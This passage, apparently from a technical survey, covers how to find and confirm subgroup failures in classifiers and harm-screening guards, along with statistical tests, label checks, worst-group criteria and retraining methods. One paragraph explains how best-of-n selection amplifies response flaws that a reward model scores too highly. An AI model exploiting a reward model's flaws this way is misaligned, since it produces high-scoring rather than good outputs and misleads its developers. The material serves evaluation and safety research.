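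*Cluster-based human-in-the-loop strategy for improving machine learning-based circulating tumor cell detection* reports a more mixed result for microscope images of blood samples. Its search of learned features found five groups with many errors. In one, a strong signal in one colour channel had leaked into another. But smeared cells and noisy images were spread across the groups, so the clustering did not isolate those faults.

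Learned features can therefore reveal at least the more conspicuous problems with how an image was made. It is still unclear whether they miss subtler ones. Researchers could settle this by adding known amounts of blur or noise to some of the images and comparing how well each method finds the altered images.

### Which method suits which data

| Situation | Where to start | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
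| Many recorded attributes | Search combinations of attributes (SliceFinder, SliceLine) | Can't find unrecorded properties |
| A known property with few labels | Predict the missing labels (CAPRA) or label the most uncertain examples (active slice discovery) | Wrong labels distort the size of a gap |
| A suspected shortcut | Read misses and false alarms separately, then cluster the model's own features | Less useful for rare or badly labelled subgroups |
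| Images and no particular suspicion | Domino, with embeddings from a separate model | Missed most planted slices |
| Suspected scanner or image-quality faults | Frequency profiles alongside learned features | Groups can be hard to describe |
| Concept labels for the training data | CB-SLICE | Can only describe failures in terms of listed concepts |
| Two language models to compare | BehaviorBox | Measures differences in prediction, not errors |

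The developer of a guard that screens messages would start with any recorded attributes, such as language, length and source, because these slices are the easiest to describe and retest. They would then cluster embeddings of the messages, looking at misses and false alarms separately. One embedding may not be enough, because an embedding that captures only meaning could place a Turkish request next to its English translation, which would scatter a failure specific to Turkish across many topics. A second embedding that preserves spelling and style could group the Turkish messages together. OODSelect, which looks for examples on which generally better models do worse, can suggest more places to look, but it doesn't describe the subsets it finds.

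Whichever method produces a slice, several people should describe it independently before they discuss it. The developer then collects messages that fit each description, whether or not the guard judged them correctly, and measures the guard's error rate on them. These messages should come from data that the algorithm has not searched, so the developer needs to set some data aside before running the algorithm.

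## Checking that a subgroup failure is real

A tester who measures a proxy on many subgroups will nearly always find one on which it appears to perform worst, even if it works equally well on all of them. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful messages in each of 20 languages, and the test set has 50 harmful messages per language. The lowest observed sensitivity will typically be about 82%, and in about four tests out of ten it will be 80% or lower. Chance alone will produce an average gap of about 15 percentage points between the best and worst languages.

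Guarding against these false alarms makes it easier to miss a real failure. The tester could report a language only if the classifier misses at least 13 of its 50 harmful messages. If all 20 languages have the usual 10% miss rate, the chance of any false report is then about 2%. But a language with twice that miss rate would be reported less than a fifth of the time.

Whether to risk a false alarm or a missed problem depends on how the result will be used. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, separate formal findings, which can bring penalties and should need strong evidence, from early warnings, where missing a problem may do more harm than a false alarm. In both cases they compare the gap with a tolerance set in advance rather than with zero, because a gap can be real and still too small to matter. Their method for formal findings gives a lower confidence bound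 on the gap. If the tolerance is five points, a bound of eight is evidence that the gap is too large. A bound of two is evidence of a gap, but not of an excessive one, and a bound of zero means the data haven't established any gap.

Chance also inflates the figures that people use to summarise inequality between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this happens to the difference between the best and worst groups and to several other common measures, most of all when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, the inflation has an exact form:

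expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

In the example with 20 languages, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.9 × 0.1 / 50 = 0.0018, so the standard deviation is 4.2 points. A tester can subtract this sampling variance. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test set. This adds more noise, which Lum and colleagues also subtract. On a well-known set of US income data, the uncorrected measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

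### How many examples a subgroup needs

In the earlier two-language example, the classifier caught 40 of 100 harmful messages in the minority language. The 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 31% to 50%. If it had caught 8 of 20, the interval would run from 22% to 61%. Either result rules out the 95% sensitivity the classifier had in the majority language, but the smaller sample gives only a rough estimate of how bad the failure is.

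These intervals come from Wilson's formula. For an observed rate p among n examples, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Many evaluations of language models use the simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which works badly in small groups. If a guard catches 20 attacks out of 20, it gives a 95% interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's interval starts at 84%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, and both take a line or two of code.

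Showing that a classifier works on a subgroup can take more data than showing that it fails. If the true sensitivity were exactly 95%, the chance of catching all of n harmful messages would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. A tester therefore needs to see the classifier catch 59 out of 59 harmful messages, or 92 out of 93, to claim at least 95% sensitivity with 95% confidence. Even a classifier with a true sensitivity of 98% would catch all 59 only about 30% of the time.

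Groups defined by several attributes rarely have that many examples. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew a test set of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. It contained 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than ten cases. The team found no detectable differences between groups in the rate of missed readmissions, but concluded that the intervals were too wide to tell whether the groups were equal. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own insurance-approval system, treats a comparison as inconclusive if it had less than an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size that matters.

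The number of examples can also overstate the amount of evidence. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a speech recognition study whose 4,282 recordings came from only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, race and gender appeared to interact, meaning that some groups' error rates differed from what the separate effects of race and gender would predict. When they first averaged the error rates over each speaker's recordings, the separate effects remained but the evidence for an interaction disappeared. The translated requests for agent guards raised the same problem, because the 1,220 steps came from only 58 requests. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for examples clustered in this way also gives unreliable intervals when there is little data.

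### JANUS: comparing suspected patterns with shuffled ones

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for a tester who has many possible explanations for a model's errors. JANUS starts from a fixed list of descriptors, which are yes-or-no properties of the examples, such as "the input is long". People or a slice-proposing algorithm can write the list, but they must not use the errors in the audit data to do so.

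The tester splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, they compute each descriptor's lift, which is the error rate among examples with the property minus the rate among those without it. They then make decoys by randomly shuffling a descriptor's yes and no labels across the examples. A decoy marks the same number of examples as the original descriptor but has no real connection with the errors, so any lift it has is due to chance.

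The decoys help set a threshold τ for the size of the lift. Let L be the number of real descriptors and K the number of decoys, and let R(τ) and D(τ) be how many of each have a lift of at least τ in either direction. The estimated false discovery proportion, the share of selected descriptors that are there by luck, is

(L / K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ)).

Suppose 12 of 200 decoys (6%) have a lift of at least 25 points. Then about 0.6 of ten real descriptors should reach that lift by chance. If six of them reach it, the estimated proportion that did so by chance is 0.6 / 6 = 10%. JANUS uses the lowest lift threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less.

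Descriptors that pass go on to the holdout set. JANUS confirms a descriptor only if its lift there has the same direction as before and is at least 10 percentage points, and both sides of the comparison have enough examples.

The researchers tried this on 160 questions they had written so that some would be harder in a known way. Each question asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a renewal code in a document full of linked tables. Half the questions took one lookup to get from a project to its code, and the other half took three. The model answered 102 correctly. JANUS confirmed six of ten descriptors.

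| Property of the question | Errors with it | Errors without it | Lift, discovery | Lift, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Three lookups, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Three lookups, indirect question, confusing extra rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Three lookups, confusing extra rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Three lookups, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
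| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six descriptions refer to much the same failure. Questions with three lookups had a 65% error rate overall. The rate was slightly lower for those that also had confusing rows or running text, so there is no sign that these features made the questions harder. JANUS confirms that errors are more common in a group, but someone still has to work out which part of the group's description is related to the errors.

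JANUS confirmed no subgroup failures on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue (150 questions) and LongBench v2 (115). SliceLine, the search tool, found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, but a search through many combinations will find some such groups by chance. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 descriptors had a lift of at least 10 points on the discovery set. Only one exceeded a threshold based on decoys, and its lift went from −36 points on the discovery set to −5 on the holdout set.

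### A standard test does as well, and small audits miss most real gaps

A tester can also allow for luck by using p-values instead of decoys. A descriptor's p-value is the share of all possible shuffles that would produce a lift at least as large as the real one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is no more than q × r / L, and selects the first r descriptors. With ten descriptors and q = 0.10, the sixth smallest p-value has to be 0.06 or less for six to pass. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the average share of false findings at or below q.

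With q = 0.10 and the same holdout check, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six descriptors as JANUS and none on the public benchmarks. With q = 0.05, it confirmed only two. Repantis and colleagues also shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any finding had to be false. JANUS confirmed something in 2.6% to 8.5% of these runs, depending on the dataset, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. On LongBench v2, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut the share of runs with a false confirmation from 8.4% to 3.7%. A tester with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties therefore has little reason to choose decoys over the standard test, though the fixed list and the holdout check are worth keeping.

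The empty results on the public benchmarks are weak evidence that the model has no weak spots there. The researchers simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern planted in each. JANUS confirmed the pattern in at most 1% of simulations when errors were 5 percentage points more common in the affected group, and in at most 9.7% when the difference was 15 points. The difference had to reach about 37 points in two of the set-ups and 47 in the third for JANUS to have an 80% chance of confirming the pattern. The planted group always made up about half of the examples, so a pattern in a rare subgroup would be even harder to detect.

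A tester can estimate the necessary size of the holdout set in advance. If the error rate is p₀ outside the group and p₁ inside it, the true difference is δ, the minimum reportable difference is c and the group makes up a share π of the examples, then an 80% chance of passing the holdout check requires roughly

n = 0.84² / (δ − c)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)].

Suppose a group supplies a tenth of the examples, the error rate elsewhere is 10%, and the minimum difference is set at 10 points. Confirming a true difference of 15 points then requires about 560 holdout examples, 56 of them in the group. Confirming a difference of 12 points requires about 3,200. If the true difference is below the minimum, the chance of confirming it eventually falls to zero as the holdout set grows, so the minimum should be smaller than any gap the tester would want to know about. The formula doesn't include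 the discovery step, which requires separate data.

### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

If a tester computes a separate 95% interval for each of 100 groups, about five will miss the true value, and the tester won't know which. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct bounds that have a 95% chance of all being correct at once. They resample the test data with replacement, keeping the sample size the same, and measure how much each group's result changes. They rescale these changes by group size and record the largest. After repeating this many times, they set every group's margin using the value that 95% of the largest changes fall below. Without the rescaling, the noisy small groups would make every margin too wide to be useful.

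Unlike simpler corrections, the method accounts for overlap between groups, such as "women" and "women under 25". In one demonstration, a model produced ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Using 4,000 simulated examples, Cherian and Candès put a lower bound on how often the ranges did so in each of 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input. They concluded with 95% confidence that the rate was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1.

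The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In their simulations with 100 to 400 examples, all the bounds in a set held together in 81% to 87% of audits, instead of the intended 90%.

Cherian and Candès use this strict standard only to declare a group safe. To flag groups for investigation, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which keeps the share of false flags to at most a tenth on average. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 as having a false-positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average. Tang and colleagues apply a strict standard to the opposite claim, that a group's gap is too large. A developer who wants to deploy a guard should have to meet the strict standard for showing that a group is safe, and a regulator who wants to fine the developer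 should have to meet the one for showing that a gap is too large.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

A hierarchical model treats the subgroups' true rates as related, so that data from all of them help to estimate each one. In a standard version, the estimate for a group is

γ × observed rate + (1 − γ) × predicted rate, with γ = σ² / (σ² + d).

The predicted rate comes from the other groups, σ² is the variance of true rates around the prediction, and d is the sampling variance of the group's own result. Suppose the prediction is 90% and σ is 5 percentage points. For a group with 50 positives, d is about 18 squared percentage points, so γ is 25 / 43 = 0.58. An observed sensitivity of 82% then gives an estimate of 85%.

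Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the approach on Microsoft's Phi-4 model, whose true accuracy on 34 types of task they knew. Using only about 27 graded answers per type, their best model reduced the typical error from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from extra information, mainly how many earlier models had answered each question correctly. Pulling the estimates for every type towards a common average barely helped. Herlihy and colleagues, using a related method, saw the largest improvements in groups of 25 patients or fewer. *DEPART* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to split the gaps between languages into a part due to the language itself and parts specific to one model or one benchmark.

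Borrowing strength can hide a failing subgroup. If a classifier catches only 4 of 10 harmful messages in a rare language, the model in the example above would estimate the classifier's sensitivity in that language at about 79%. The Wilson interval from that language's data alone runs from 17% to 69%. The hierarchical estimate is more accurate on average because it discounts extreme results, but it also discounts them when the subgroup really is failing. The tester should report both the estimate and the interval, and collect more examples when they disagree this much.

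### Why a real gap need not be a defect of the proxy

More data can establish that a gap exists, but not why it exists. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally when groups differ, for instance because some groups have harder cases. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of plain threats and 60% of veiled ones in every language. If 90% of the threats in one language are plain and only 40% in another, its sensitivity will be 91.5% in the first language and 74% in the second.

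To test this explanation, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match the group's mix of cases, then compare the two results. In this example the reweighted sensitivity would also be 74%, so the mix explains the entire gap. If the group's sensitivity were 64% instead, something else would have to account for the other 10 points.

What the tester should hold fixed depends on how the groups differ. The table applies to models that don't use group membership.

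| Difference between groups | Example | What explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | More veiled threats in one language | The features of the messages |
| Base rate | Harm is more common in one language but looks the same | Whether the message is harmful |
| Meaning of the same features | A word is a slur in one community and friendly in another | Neither alone |
| Appearance of harm | Equally common harm, but in different slang | Neither alone |

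A difference in base rate changes precision but not sensitivity or the false-positive rate, so a tester who compared only precision would wrongly attribute the gap to the classifier. If the classifier uses group membership, sensitivity can differ too, because a classifier that has learned a group's low rate of harm will give that group's messages lower scores.

Another useful check is to compare messages from different groups that have the same score. Among messages that a classifier rates 70% likely to be harmful, about 70% should be harmful in every group. If the figure is 70% in one language and 90% in another, the score is defective because it means different things in the two languages.

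A subgroup failure still matters once it has been explained. The classifier in the example may be worse at detecting veiled threats than it needs to be. Pfohl and colleagues warn that reweighting can't distinguish a poorly trained model from an unavoidable limit. Either way, people who write in the second language are exposed to the threats it misses. The explanation still helps the developer, who now knows to collect veiled threats in every language instead of more messages of all kinds in one language.

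Reweighting can also hide a real gap if the tester matches messages on the wrong features. A message's full text reveals its language, so no English message would match a Turkish one. Matching on the full text would therefore compare the Turkish messages only with themselves and never find an unexplained gap. The tester has to match on properties that occur in both languages, such as the kind of threat, and avoid matching on anything through which the language itself causes errors, such as bad translation.

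Subgroup performance gaps can have different explanations even on similar tasks. Pfohl and colleagues trained models on US census records and compared their performance across racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the groups' recorded characteristics explained much of the gap when the models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally did not when they predicted whether someone had public health insurance.

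These checks assume that the test examples represent the group. Kawano and colleagues sampled conversations that users had rated, making rejected responses about twice as likely to appear. The estimates of satisfaction stayed wrong as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

### Testing for faulty reference labels

*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) notes that a fairness audit relies on accurate labels. A few errors can create a large gap. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages in a language are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers with a poor grasp of the language label all the harmful messages correctly but also mark 5% of the harmless ones as harmful, independently of the classifier's mistakes. The tester would then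 see roughly these counts.

| Classifier's verdict | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 92 | 43 |
| Not flagged | 53 | 812 |

The apparent sensitivity is 92 / 145, or about 63%, although the true figure is 90%. Wrong labels can also hide a failure. If the classifier caught only 60 of the 100 harmful messages, and the reviewers recognised those 60 and five others, its apparent sensitivity would be 60 / 65, or about 92%.

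To check the labels, the tester can draw random messages from all four cells and give them to fluent, experienced reviewers who see neither the original label nor the classifier's verdict. The tester then estimates how many messages in each cell are truly harmful, weighting each sample by the size of its cell, and recalculates the sensitivity. The comparison group needs the same check, because its labels may be wrong too.

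Rechecking only the cases where the classifier and the labels disagree would take less work but bias the result in the classifier's favour. Any label that changed would turn one of its apparent mistakes into a correct answer, and the recheck would not find harmful messages that both the classifier and the first reviewers had missed.

Harmful messages that both the classifier and the labels missed are in the largest cell, where they are hardest to find. Suppose the new reviewers find that 90 of the 92 flagged messages labelled harmful really are harmful, along with 10 of the 53 apparent misses and none of the 43 apparent false alarms. They also read 100 of the 812 messages that the classifier and the labels both treated as harmless, and find no harm. The best estimate of sensitivity is now 90%, and most of the apparent failure was due to bad labels. But with 95% confidence, the reviewers can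 only say that fewer than about 3% of the 812 messages are harmful. There could still be up to 24 more misses, which would lower the sensitivity to 73%. To rule that out, the reviewers would have to read several hundred more messages from that cell.

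## Setting a pass criterion for the worst group and acting on a failure

A classifier's overall sensitivity on a test set predicts its sensitivity in use only if the mix of groups stays the same. In the two-language example, sensitivity is 95% in the majority language, 40% in the minority language and 89.5% overall. If half of the harmful messages were in the minority language instead of a tenth, overall sensitivity would fall to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%. The classifier would miss 325 of every 1,000 harmful messages instead of 105.

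### The worst group sets the limit for every mix

Let e_g be the error rate in group g, q_g the group's share of all cases, and e_max the highest error rate in any group. The overall error rate is the weighted average Σ q_g × e_g. No group's rate exceeds e_max and the shares add up to 1, so

Σ q_g × e_g ≤ Σ q_g × e_max = e_max.

The two sides are equal when every case comes from the worst group. The worst group's error rate, 60% in the example, is therefore the highest overall error rate that any mix of the same groups can produce. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use this equality to train models for an unknown future mix.

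The limit holds only for the listed groups, and only if each group's error rate stays the same. If people writing in the minority language switched from plain threats to veiled ones, sensitivity there could fall below 40%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a similar experiment on bird photographs, in which most existing methods lost notable worst-group accuracy when the species within a minority group changed.

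### Why the mix changes in use

An overall rate can change when the population or its equipment changes. In the UK breast screening study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's system would have called back about 6.6% of the women examined on two Hologic scanner models. Nearly all of the examinations used the older model. If clinics replaced every older scanner and nothing else differed, the rate would rise to the newer model's 10.9%.

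Attackers deliberately change the mix of attacks they use. Two families of attacks that Alotaibi and Ahmed tried against a guard succeeded 3% and 19% of the time, so the average success rate in a test with equal numbers of both would be 11%. An attacker who discovers which family works better will stop using the other and succeed 19% of the time.

Optimising against a proxy can have the same effect without an attacker. Suppose 1% of a language model's responses have a flaw that makes a reward model score them above all others. If a developer generates 16 responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will be flawed whenever any of the 16 is, which happens 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15% of the time. With 100 responses, the figure is 63%. Training the language model on the scores also makes flawed responses more common, because it makes high-scoring responses more likely. A flaw that raised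 the score less reliably would spread less, but a test on the original model's responses would still give it too little weight.

### Comparing criteria

Suppose the developer could replace the example classifier, A, with classifier B, which catches 80% of harmful messages in each language. The table shows how both classifiers do on several criteria, using the same 900 harmful messages in the majority language and 100 in the minority language. The last two rows give each miss in the majority language a weight of 1.

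| Criterion | A (95% and 40%) | B (80% and 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall sensitivity | 89.5% | 80% |
| At least 75% in each language | Fails | Passes |
| Lower confidence bound of at least 75% in each language | Fails | Undecided in the minority language |
| Gap of at most 10 points | Fails | Passes |
| Total cost if all misses cost the same | 105 | 200 |
| Total cost if a minority-language miss costs five times as much | 345 | 280 |

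A floor for every group is easy to explain and limits the harm to each group on the list. But with many small groups, some good classifiers will fall below the floor in at least one of them by chance, as in the earlier example of 20 languages.

Applying the floor to the lower end of each group's confidence interval makes the developer responsible for showing that the classifier works. Classifier B caught 80 of 100 harmful messages in the minority language, which gives a 95% interval from 71% to 87%. That doesn't establish a sensitivity of 75%, because B would have had to catch 84. A group with fewer than 12 harmful messages can't pass even if the classifier catches every one. A tester should therefore report a pass if the whole interval is above the floor, a failure if it is all below, and "undecided" if the floor lies inside it. An undecided group needs more test data before anyone changes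 the classifier.

A limit on the gap between groups is a poor criterion by itself. A classifier that catches 60% in both languages would pass, while one that catches 95% in one language and 80% in the other would fail, although it is better in both. A developer could also meet the limit by making the classifier worse in the majority language. The limit makes more sense alongside a floor, when unequal treatment is itself a concern.

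A weighted average can count some misses more than others. If a miss in the minority language counts k times as much as any other miss, the total is 45 + 60k for A and 180 + 20k for B, so B is the better choice once k is above about 3.4. Choosing k may be difficult, but using an ordinary average amounts to setting k to 1. Even with this weighting, a small enough group can fail badly without much effect on the total.

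Calibration within groups concerns the meaning of the scores. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, describe two versions, both of which can cover a large number of overlapping groups. Multiaccuracy requires the average difference between the score f(X) and the true outcome Y to be small in every group:

E[(f(X) − Y) × g(X)] ≤ α,

where g(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and α is the tolerance. (A full check also needs the same limit in the other direction.) Multicalibration is stricter, because scores at each level must also match the actual share of harmful messages in every group.

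Calibration is valuable when people act on the probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier catches anything. If 10% of the messages in a minority language are harmful, a classifier that gives every message in that language a score of 10% is perfectly calibrated there, but it will catch none of the harmful ones at any threshold above 10%.

Some groups are harder to predict than others, so a fixed performance floor may be out of reach for one group and too lenient for another. Multi-group learning, which Zhang and colleagues study, uses a relative standard. For each group, the model's average loss (a measure of error) should be close to that of the best model for that group in a given set. A large gap means that better performance on the group is possible, but a small gap doesn't make the model safe to use, because even the best model in the set may perform poorly.

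### When the average is the better guide

The developer should choose classifier A if every miss does the same harm and there is good reason to expect the minority language to keep supplying about 10% of harmful messages. At that share, A catches 895 of every 1,000 harmful messages and B catches 800. B catches more only when the share exceeds 27%, because A's overall sensitivity then falls below 80%.

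The average is also more reliable when groups are too small to measure separately. And a model with high worst-group accuracy can do poorly on other measures. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. On the datasets they use to illustrate this conflict, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning the lowest precision among the model's categories. A hospital that chose a program by worst-group accuracy alone could get one whose alarms were often false.

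These arguments are weakest for guards, because attackers keep changing the mix, and stronger for a program that sorts routine documents from a steady source.

### Selecting a model by its worst group

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on validation data, which they hold back from training. If they choose by average accuracy, they may discard the versions that work best for the worst group. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) measured this loss for seven training methods on four datasets in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Choosing by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy on the test data by 10.4 to 24.4 percentage points, or about 16 on average. Only one of the seven methods lost more than 20 points, although Yang and colleagues cite the result as a drop of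 over 20%.

Choosing a model by worst-group accuracy requires validation data with group labels. Yang and colleagues propose using worst-class accuracy instead, which is the accuracy on whichever category the model handles worst and requires only the ordinary labels. For a harm classifier, it is the lower of sensitivity and the share of harmless messages that the classifier does not flag. They used different measures to decide when to stop training, then compared each resulting model with the one that had the best worst-group accuracy on the test data.

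| Measure used for selection | Average shortfall, six datasets | Online comments | Chest X-rays (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 points | 3.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Balanced accuracy (average over the classes) | 2.7 points | 3.5 points | 1.3 points |
| AUC | 8.4 points | 8.2 points | 10.4 points |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 points | 13.7 points | 30.9 points |

Worst-class accuracy probably works well because many of these datasets have one rare class. A model can then get high overall accuracy by rarely predicting that class, which hurts its performance on every group that contains it. But worst-class accuracy can't replace a test on each group. In the two-language example, it equals the overall sensitivity of 89.5%, even though sensitivity in one language is only 40%.

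Group labels are of limited help when a group has very few examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of correcting biased image classifiers. For most of their tests, the rarest groups had only eight training images and two validation images each. They selected models by the average of the group accuracies, and this average consistently overstated performance on the test data. In one experiment, they tried a correction at different layers of a network that recognises blond hair. The validation score was highest when they applied the correction at the first layer, but test performance was best at the sixth.

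With two images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time will classify both correctly in a quarter of cases, so among 20 equally poor models, about five will score 100% on that group. Choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy alone would have been at least as vulnerable, since a single image can decide which group is worst.

Zhang and colleagues found that sample size had a similar effect in simulations where the model with the lowest overall loss was not the best for the worst group. Tuning for the worst group improved that group's results when there were 26,000 training examples. With only 260, it was unreliable, and for one method it gave the worst group a higher loss than tuning for overall loss did. They recommend tuning for overall loss when validation data are scarce.

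Averaging accuracy over several of the worst groups can make model selection more stable. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) redrew photographs in different visual styles, so that each combination of subject and style formed a group. On texture images with 16 or more groups, selecting by the average of the three worst groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than selecting by the single worst. With 64 groups, even selecting by overall accuracy did slightly better than selecting by the single worst group.

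Some newer methods try to do without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) selects models by their accuracy on the worst of the groups that the model itself infers. It stops training only when this accuracy has fallen below its previous best by more than

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the accuracy and n the size of the worst group. For an accuracy of 80% on 50 examples, the margin is 11 points, so the method ignores smaller drops as possible noise. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 89.3% worst-group accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs without any group labels, and 90.9% with labels on the validation data. The paper limits this finding to cases where the validation data resemble the test data.

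In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), choosing the strength of a training adjustment without group labels raised average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points. The paper advises leaving the adjustment off unless the developer has group-labelled data or some other requirement fixed in advance. A developer with no group labels could use worst-class accuracy to choose among models, but should still label a test set by group before deciding whether the chosen model passes.

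### Collecting or rebalancing data

When a group fails because it was rare in training, the obvious remedy is to collect more examples of it, as Jigsaw did with harmless comments that mention certain identities. Adding more data of every kind may not help. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got good results by discarding data until all groups were the same size, which removes the imbalance that makes a shortcut useful.

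Balancing the groups doesn't always work either. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that the effect of balancing depends on how well a pretrained network's features already separate the groups. The developer therefore has to test the retrained model rather than assume that equal numbers will produce equal performance.

### Retraining with more weight on the worst group

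Instead of the average loss, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss under the worst possible mix:

minimise over models: max over q of Σ q_g × L_g,

where L_g is the average loss in group g and q is any set of group shares. By the argument at the start of this section, the maximum is the worst group's loss. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the model using the weighted loss.

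Group DRO, which trains a model to minimise its loss on the worst group, can fail when a large network memorises its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up less than 1% of the training examples. When they trained the networks until almost no training errors remained, group DRO had little left to correct, and worst-group accuracy on new photographs was 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. Stopping earlier raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 88.3%, with an average accuracy of 91.8%, three points lower than that of fully trained ordinary networks. On the task of judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, early-stopped group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered the average from 82.8% to 81.4%.

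Part of such gains comes from choosing models by their worst-group accuracy. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method this way, ordinary training reached 79.7% accuracy on the worst group of the same celebrity photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy in their tests.

| Data | Ordinary training | Equal-sized groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
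| Birds on land or water | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| Pairs of sentences | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| Online comments | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Discarding data until the groups were equal in size came within 1.7 points of group DRO on average and trained about seven times faster. Group DRO did much better only on the sentence pairs, so a developer with group labels could reasonably try discarding data first.

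Both methods need enough examples of the failing group. With eight training images in the rarest group, Delzer and Bender found that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on blond hair only from 38.2% to 39.4% in one test and from 40.6% to 43.0% in another. On tissue slides, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 53.9% and from 42.1% to 75.6%. They applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, which may have limited the gains.

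The method with the best average results in their study doesn't use group labels. It alters images until the classifier's prediction changes, and an expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. On one of the blond-hair tests it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.6% to 67.9%, but on one set of tissue slides accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Bender had helped to develop the method. The study used an unbiased model in place of the expert, so the method's performance with real experts is uncertain.

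### Retraining on estimated groups

GEORGE, Sohoni and colleagues' method, applies group DRO without subgroup labels. It first trains an ordinary model and clusters the examples of each class by the model's internal features. It searches for small clusters, since rare subgroups often form them, and discards those that seem spurious. It then trains a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keeps the version that performs best on its worst cluster.

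Worst-subgroup accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on the bird photographs and from 40.3% to 53.7% on the celebrity photographs, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 and 1.1 points. On skin lesions, the AUC for the hardest subgroup hardly changed, and the overall AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.927. Group DRO with true subgroup labels did much better on the celebrity photographs, reaching 89.3% on the worst subgroup. Clustering with features from a separate pretrained network closed most of that gap, but did worse than the standard version on the other datasets.

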